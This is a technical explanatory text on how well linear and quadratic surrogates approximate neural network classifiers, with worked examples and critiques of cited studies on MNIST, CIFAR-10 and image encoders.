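For MNIST, the task was to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, which the best linear classifier does with about 87% accuracy. The network had four convolutional layers and two further layers of 2,000 units. When it first performed as well as the linear classifier, the share was 0.79. Nakkiran and colleagues got a share of 0.52 for a random classifier that is just as accurate but makes its mistakes independently of the image.

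To interpret these two figures, suppose the two groups of digits are equally common, and the network and the other classifier are both right on 87% of each group.

| Mistakes the two have in common | Both right | Both wrong | Answers differ | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 13% | 0% | 1 |
| Half | 80.5% | 6.5% | 13% | 0.79 |
| Only those that coincide by chance | 75.7% | 1.7% | 22.6% | 0.52 |

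The last row reproduces the reported value for the random classifier. The reported 0.79 is the value expected if the network and the linear classifier shared half their mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that almost all of the early progress is linear. That is a generous description of the MNIST result, since even a random classifier of the same accuracy accounts for half of that progress. Their evidence is stronger for a CIFAR-10 task, where the share was 0.74 for the linear classifier and 0.02 for the random one.

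They also report that the network kept the linear part as training continued. The performance correlation levelled off near the linear classifier's information about the label and stayed there, even after the network had fitted every training image.

On MNIST this plateau is weak evidence. A linear classifier with 87% accuracy gives 0.44 bits of information about the label. A network that was always right would have a performance correlation of exactly 0.44 bits with any classifier of that accuracy, whether or not the two worked in similar ways. If we assume the network is 99% accurate, a classifier with 87% accuracy that makes its errors at random already reaches 0.42 bits. That network gives 0.92 bits about the label, so the linear classifier accounts for less than half of its success.

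A network can also match a linear classifier on the data without being a linear function. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small network on points that lay almost along a line, with labels that followed a linear rule apart from 10% noise. After a few hundred steps, its predictions on the data closely matched a linear classifier's, but its decision boundary was far from straight away from the data.

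### Linear and quadratic surrogates during training

Belrose and Rigg applied the same idea to surrogates of the scores themselves. They expected the R-squared of a linear surrogate to start high and fall as the network learned, and that of a quadratic surrogate to fall only later.

A quadratic surrogate has a coefficient for every pixel, every squared pixel and every product of two pixels, so it can represent how one pixel's effect depends on another. For on/off pixels, the earlier network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two pixels is lit computes x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2. A quadratic surrogate reproduces this exactly, while a linear one can have an R-squared of 0.

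784 pixels have 307,720 squares and pairwise products. The table of covariances between them would have about 95 billion entries, too many to fit in a large graphics processor's memory. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from coefficients that are correct for independent standard Gaussian pixels and refined them by gradient descent. They computed the linear surrogates directly from the network's weights, using the closed-form method described earlier.

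The network had one hidden ReLU layer and trained on MNIST in batches of 64, so one pass through the training images took about 940 steps. Belrose and Rigg measured the unexplained variance (1 minus R-squared) of both surrogates at many points in training. It fell for both in the first few hundred steps, so the network was briefly becoming simpler. The linear surrogate's unexplained variance began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, a little over four passes through the data. The quadratic surrogate's unexplained variance hardly changed over the same period. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use pairs of pixels.

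The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the surrogates' probabilities and the network's also showed the linear surrogate's sharp rise, but not the early fall. The evidence that the network first becomes simpler therefore depends on the measure.

At the end of training, the quadratic surrogate accounted for over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. This figure doesn't measure how linear the network is. Because a quadratic surrogate includes all the linear terms, the best one always fits at least as well as the best linear one, and it can fit much better, as the two-pixel network shows. Belrose and Rigg plot the linear surrogate's unexplained variance but don't state its final value.

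Both surrogates were measured on synthetic images drawn from the Gaussian mixture described earlier, which lack the sharp-edged strokes and exact zeros of real digits. The 95% could be higher or lower on real test images, and checking would only require running the network and the surrogate on them.

### How the map of the 3 changed

Belrose and Rigg plotted the linear coefficients for the digit 3 over a much longer training run. A 3 emerged from the early noise, then deteriorated late in training. The quadratic surrogate's pair coefficients also split into image-shaped maps, like those of the bilinear networks. The most important of these maps began to look like a 3 later than the linear map did, and it developed visual artefacts at the end of training.

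The statistics of the digits stayed the same throughout, so the changes in the linear map came from the network's weights. Belrose and Rigg attribute the late deterioration to overfitting.

The paper's text puts the clearest linear map between steps 4,096 and 16,384, but a caption puts it at the point where unexplained variance was lowest. In the shorter run, the linear surrogate's unexplained variance had already risen sharply by step 4,000. If the long run followed a similar timetable, the two accounts conflict. This matters for reading the maps, because the text would then imply that the map looks most like a digit after the surrogate's fit has worsened, rather than when the fit is best.

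### Removing the surrogate's directions from the images

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the network depends on the pixel patterns that the linear surrogates pick out. The surrogate for each of the ten logits has 784 pixel coefficients. A singular value decomposition of these ten lists of coefficients gives ten perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much they contribute to the coefficients. Each direction is a pattern the size of an input image.

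Removing a direction from an image means measuring how much of the direction the image contains and subtracting that amount. For example, a two-pixel image might have brightnesses of 1 and 0.5, and the direction might be (0.6, 0.8), whose squared entries sum to 1.

amount = 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1

new image = (1 − 0.6, 0.5 − 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3)

A surrogate with coefficients of 3 and 4, which point in the direction removed from the image, predicts 5 plus its intercept for the original image. For the new image it predicts only the intercept, because 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0. Once all ten directions are removed, the surrogate gives every image the same ten logits and can do no better than chance. The network could still do better than chance on these images, because their construction guarantees only that the surrogate fails.

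Removing four directions from every test image cut the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten left it at about the level of guessing. The network's accuracy fell along with the surrogates' as more directions were removed. Ten directions are only 1.3% of the 784 in which an image can vary, and people could still read the digits.

The experiment is good evidence that the trained network's output depends on these directions, but not that the dependence is linear. Suppose a logit depends on a single direction through ReLU(t − 2), where t is the amount of the direction in the image and follows a standard Gaussian distribution. By Stein's lemma, the surrogate's coefficients point in exactly that direction, so removing it would make the logit the same for every image. But the surrogate still predicts the logit poorly, with an R-squared of only 0.09, because the logit is zero for 98%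 of images and increases with t only for the rest.

The experiment also doesn't show that the altered images had lost the information about which digit they contained. In the earlier network whose logit was 5A, setting A to zero in every image makes the logit zero, but the neighbouring pixel B would still predict 81% of the original logit's variance. A network retrained on the altered images could learn to use B. People could still read the altered MNIST digits, which suggests that those images also kept information about the digit.

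Part of the damage may occur because the altered images are unlike any in the training data, since they can contain negative brightnesses. Belrose and Rigg don't report a comparison with other directions. Removing ten random directions would be an easy control to run but a weak one, because on average they contain only 1.3% of an image's squared brightness. A stricter control would remove ten other directions that alter the images as much as the surrogate's do.

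### Single pixels and pairs of pixels

If every pixel is either on or off, any function of the image is a sum of a constant and terms for each pixel, each pair of pixels, each group of three, and so on. Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks Based Classifiers for Categorical Inputs*, split a digit network into these terms. They set each MNIST pixel to 1 if it was brighter than its average over the training images and to 0 otherwise, then trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units. The hidden units used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU.

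The terms come from feeding the network artificial inputs, not from a regression on digits. The term for a pixel is the logit with only that pixel lit minus the logit for a blank input. For a pair it is

(logit with both lit) − (logit with only the first lit) − (logit with only the second lit) + (logit with neither lit)

The network that outputs 1 only when two pixels are both lit has a pair term of 1 and single-pixel terms of 0. Cutting the sum off after the single-pixel terms would give 0 for every image, so Zamuner and De Los Rios first move as much as possible from the pair terms into the simpler ones. For this network, that makes each single-pixel term 0.5 and the constant −0.25. A least-squares surrogate has the same coefficients when each pixel is lit independently half the time.

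They then classified the images with the whole network and with the shortened sums.

| | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 94.8% | 91.4% |
| Constant, single pixels and pairs | 90.1% | 90.8% |
| Constant and single pixels | 70.5% | 72.5% |

On held-out images, removing all terms beyond pixel pairs lowers the score by 0.6 percentage points, and removing the pairs as well lowers it by another 18.3. This agrees with Belrose and Rigg's finding that a quadratic surrogate closely approximates the network. On the training images, removing the terms beyond pairs lowers the score by 4.7 points, so much of what they add may be memorised detail that doesn't carry over to new handwriting.

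A linear surrogate could exceed 72.5%. Images in which every pixel is lit at random half the time look nothing like handwriting, so a surrogate fitted to real digits would have different coefficients. Borji and Lin's logistic regression reached 92.46% on ordinary greyscale MNIST images, more than this whole network, so a linear model can classify digits much better than the single-pixel terms do.

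These accuracies also measure agreement with the labels, not with the network. The single-pixel sum must disagree with the network on at least 18.9% of held-out images, because their accuracies differ by that much. The sum with pairs could disagree with the network on anywhere from 0.6% to 17.8% of them, depending on how many mistakes they share.

For the digit 0, the single-pixel terms highlight the ring and the hole separately. The strongest pair terms for non-adjacent pixels link the ring to the hole, which a template can't do. These terms matter when one pixel in the pair is lit and the other is dark.

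### Changing pixels and comparing the results

Anyone with a trained network can test its coefficient map directly by changing some pixels in an image and comparing the predicted change in the logit with the actual change. The predicted change is the sum of each changed pixel's coefficient times its change in brightness. The intercept cancels, so the test checks only the coefficients.

The earlier one-pixel example shows what the test can find. The logit climbs from 0 to 6 between brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6, and the surrogate has a coefficient of about 9.7 and an R-squared of 0.97.

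| Change in brightness | Predicted change in logit | Actual change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.92 | 3 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.84 | 6 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.97 | 3 |

The surrogate predicts large changes well. Its predictions for small changes are too high or too low, depending on where the changes start, even though its R-squared is nearly 1.

Researchers have formal versions of this test for explanations of single images, which give each pixel a number for its contribution to the score. One is Sensitivity-n, from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). An explanation has this property if setting any n pixels to zero lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. Ancona and colleagues prove that an explanation can have the property for every n only if the network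 behaves linearly. For example, no explanation can have it for every n in the network that needs two lit pixels. When both are lit, switching off either one lowers the output by 1, so each contribution must be 1. Switching off both should then lower the output by 2, but it also lowers it by 1.

In practice, researchers measure how well the sums and the falls correlate over many random sets of pixels. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports correlations of at most about 0.1 for explanations of two deep networks trained on photographs. They rose to about 0.3 when square tiles replaced scattered pixels. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) still uses a similar test, with 100 random sets that each contain about 5% of the inputs. Correlation ignores scale, so it would be the same if every coefficient on a map were ten times too large.

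Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* by averaging the squared gap between the predicted and actual changes. They call this average infidelity, and it is 1.27 in the table above. They argue that removing scattered pixels from a photograph means little because the surrounding pixels contain almost the same information, so they prefer to remove whole squares.

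Setting pixels to zero suits MNIST even less, because about four-fifths of an average digit is zero already. A random 5% of the pixels is 39 pixels, of which only seven or eight would change, and the test would never add ink. Copying squares from other digits avoids both problems:

1. Take 1,000 test images that played no part in fitting the surrogate.
2. In each image, replace a square of 6 by 6 pixels with the same square from another test image, and skip any pair whose squares are identical.
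3. Multiply each pixel's change in brightness by its coefficient and add up the products.
4. Run the network on the image before and after the change, and subtract the first score from the second. This has to be the same score that the surrogate was fitted to, such as the mean-subtracted logit.
5. Compute 1 − (mean squared gap) / (mean squared actual change).

The result is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the map does no better than predicting no change. For the four changes in the table it is 0.91, which is high only because the large changes dominate the average. Plotting the predicted changes against the actual ones would make the two bad predictions easy to see. It also helps to separate squares that add ink from squares that remove it, and squares in the middle from squares at the edge.

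A low result can mean that no set of coefficients would predict these score changes well, or only that the map's coefficients are the wrong ones for predicting them. Yeh and colleagues show that the explanation with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit of the score changes to the pixel changes. An analyst can fit such a regression to half of the altered images, pooling all the digits, and test it on the other half. If it predicts the changes much better than the coefficient map does, the map mainly reflects how whole digits differ from one another. If it does no better, the network's response to these squares isn't close to linear.

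The outcome depends on which changes the analyst makes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the distribution of changes as part of the definition of infidelity. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) reports that revealing parts of photographs in nested patches raised a network's total response by about 80%, though little of the increase was evidence for the class. Altered images can also look unlike any real data. A square copied from an 8 into a 1 may leave a stroke that ends abruptly, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary handwriting. Copying only between images of the same digit makes such breaks less common, but it tests only differences among images of that digit.

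### Deeper networks

The best recent measurements on deeper networks concern very small changes to photographs. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. They used each encoder's slopes at the original image to predict its response to a change, and recorded how large the change could become before the prediction was off by more than 10% in size or direction. This measures linearity only near each image, so the results don't convert into an R-squared for a surrogate fitted across a whole dataset.

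The encoders were approximately linear only for very small changes to an image. For random changes spread over the whole image, the median limit of the linear range was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels in seven trained encoders, where one grey level is one step on the 0-to-255 scale. For comparison, rounding an image to whole grey levels typically introduces an error of 0.29. The limit was even lower for changes in the directions to which the encoders were most sensitive. Results were similar for convolutional networks and transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another.

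The slope at one image therefore poorly predicts how the output changes when a pixel goes from black to white. A regression coefficient has less of this problem, because least squares fits it to differences between whole images. In the one-pixel example above, the slope at a brightness of 0.2 is zero, but the surrogate predicts the change from 0.2 to 0.8 almost exactly.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters a classifier's answer. It treats the classifier as linear, steps to where the answer should change and goes 2% further. If the classifier were linear over that distance, the first step would always succeed. In four classifiers trained on photographs, it succeeded for 8.5% to 39.4% of images. Another method takes a small step meant to raise the classifier's confidence. The confidence score moved in the direction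 predicted from the classifier's slopes for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

As in the digit networks, linearity declined early in training. Szymkowiak and colleagues followed one convolutional network through 128 passes over its training photographs. The median limit stayed above 13 grey levels for the first third of a pass, fell to 1.4 by the end of the first pass and finished at 0.17. In networks of 8 to 218 layers trained on CIFAR-10, the limit was inversely proportional to depth before training but nearly the same at every depth afterwards.

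The linear range also depended on what the network had to learn. When Szymkowiak and colleagues shuffled the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images, so that a network could only memorise them, the range extended two and a half to three times as far as with the true labels. So a network can be closer to linear around each image and still have learned nothing useful about the classes.
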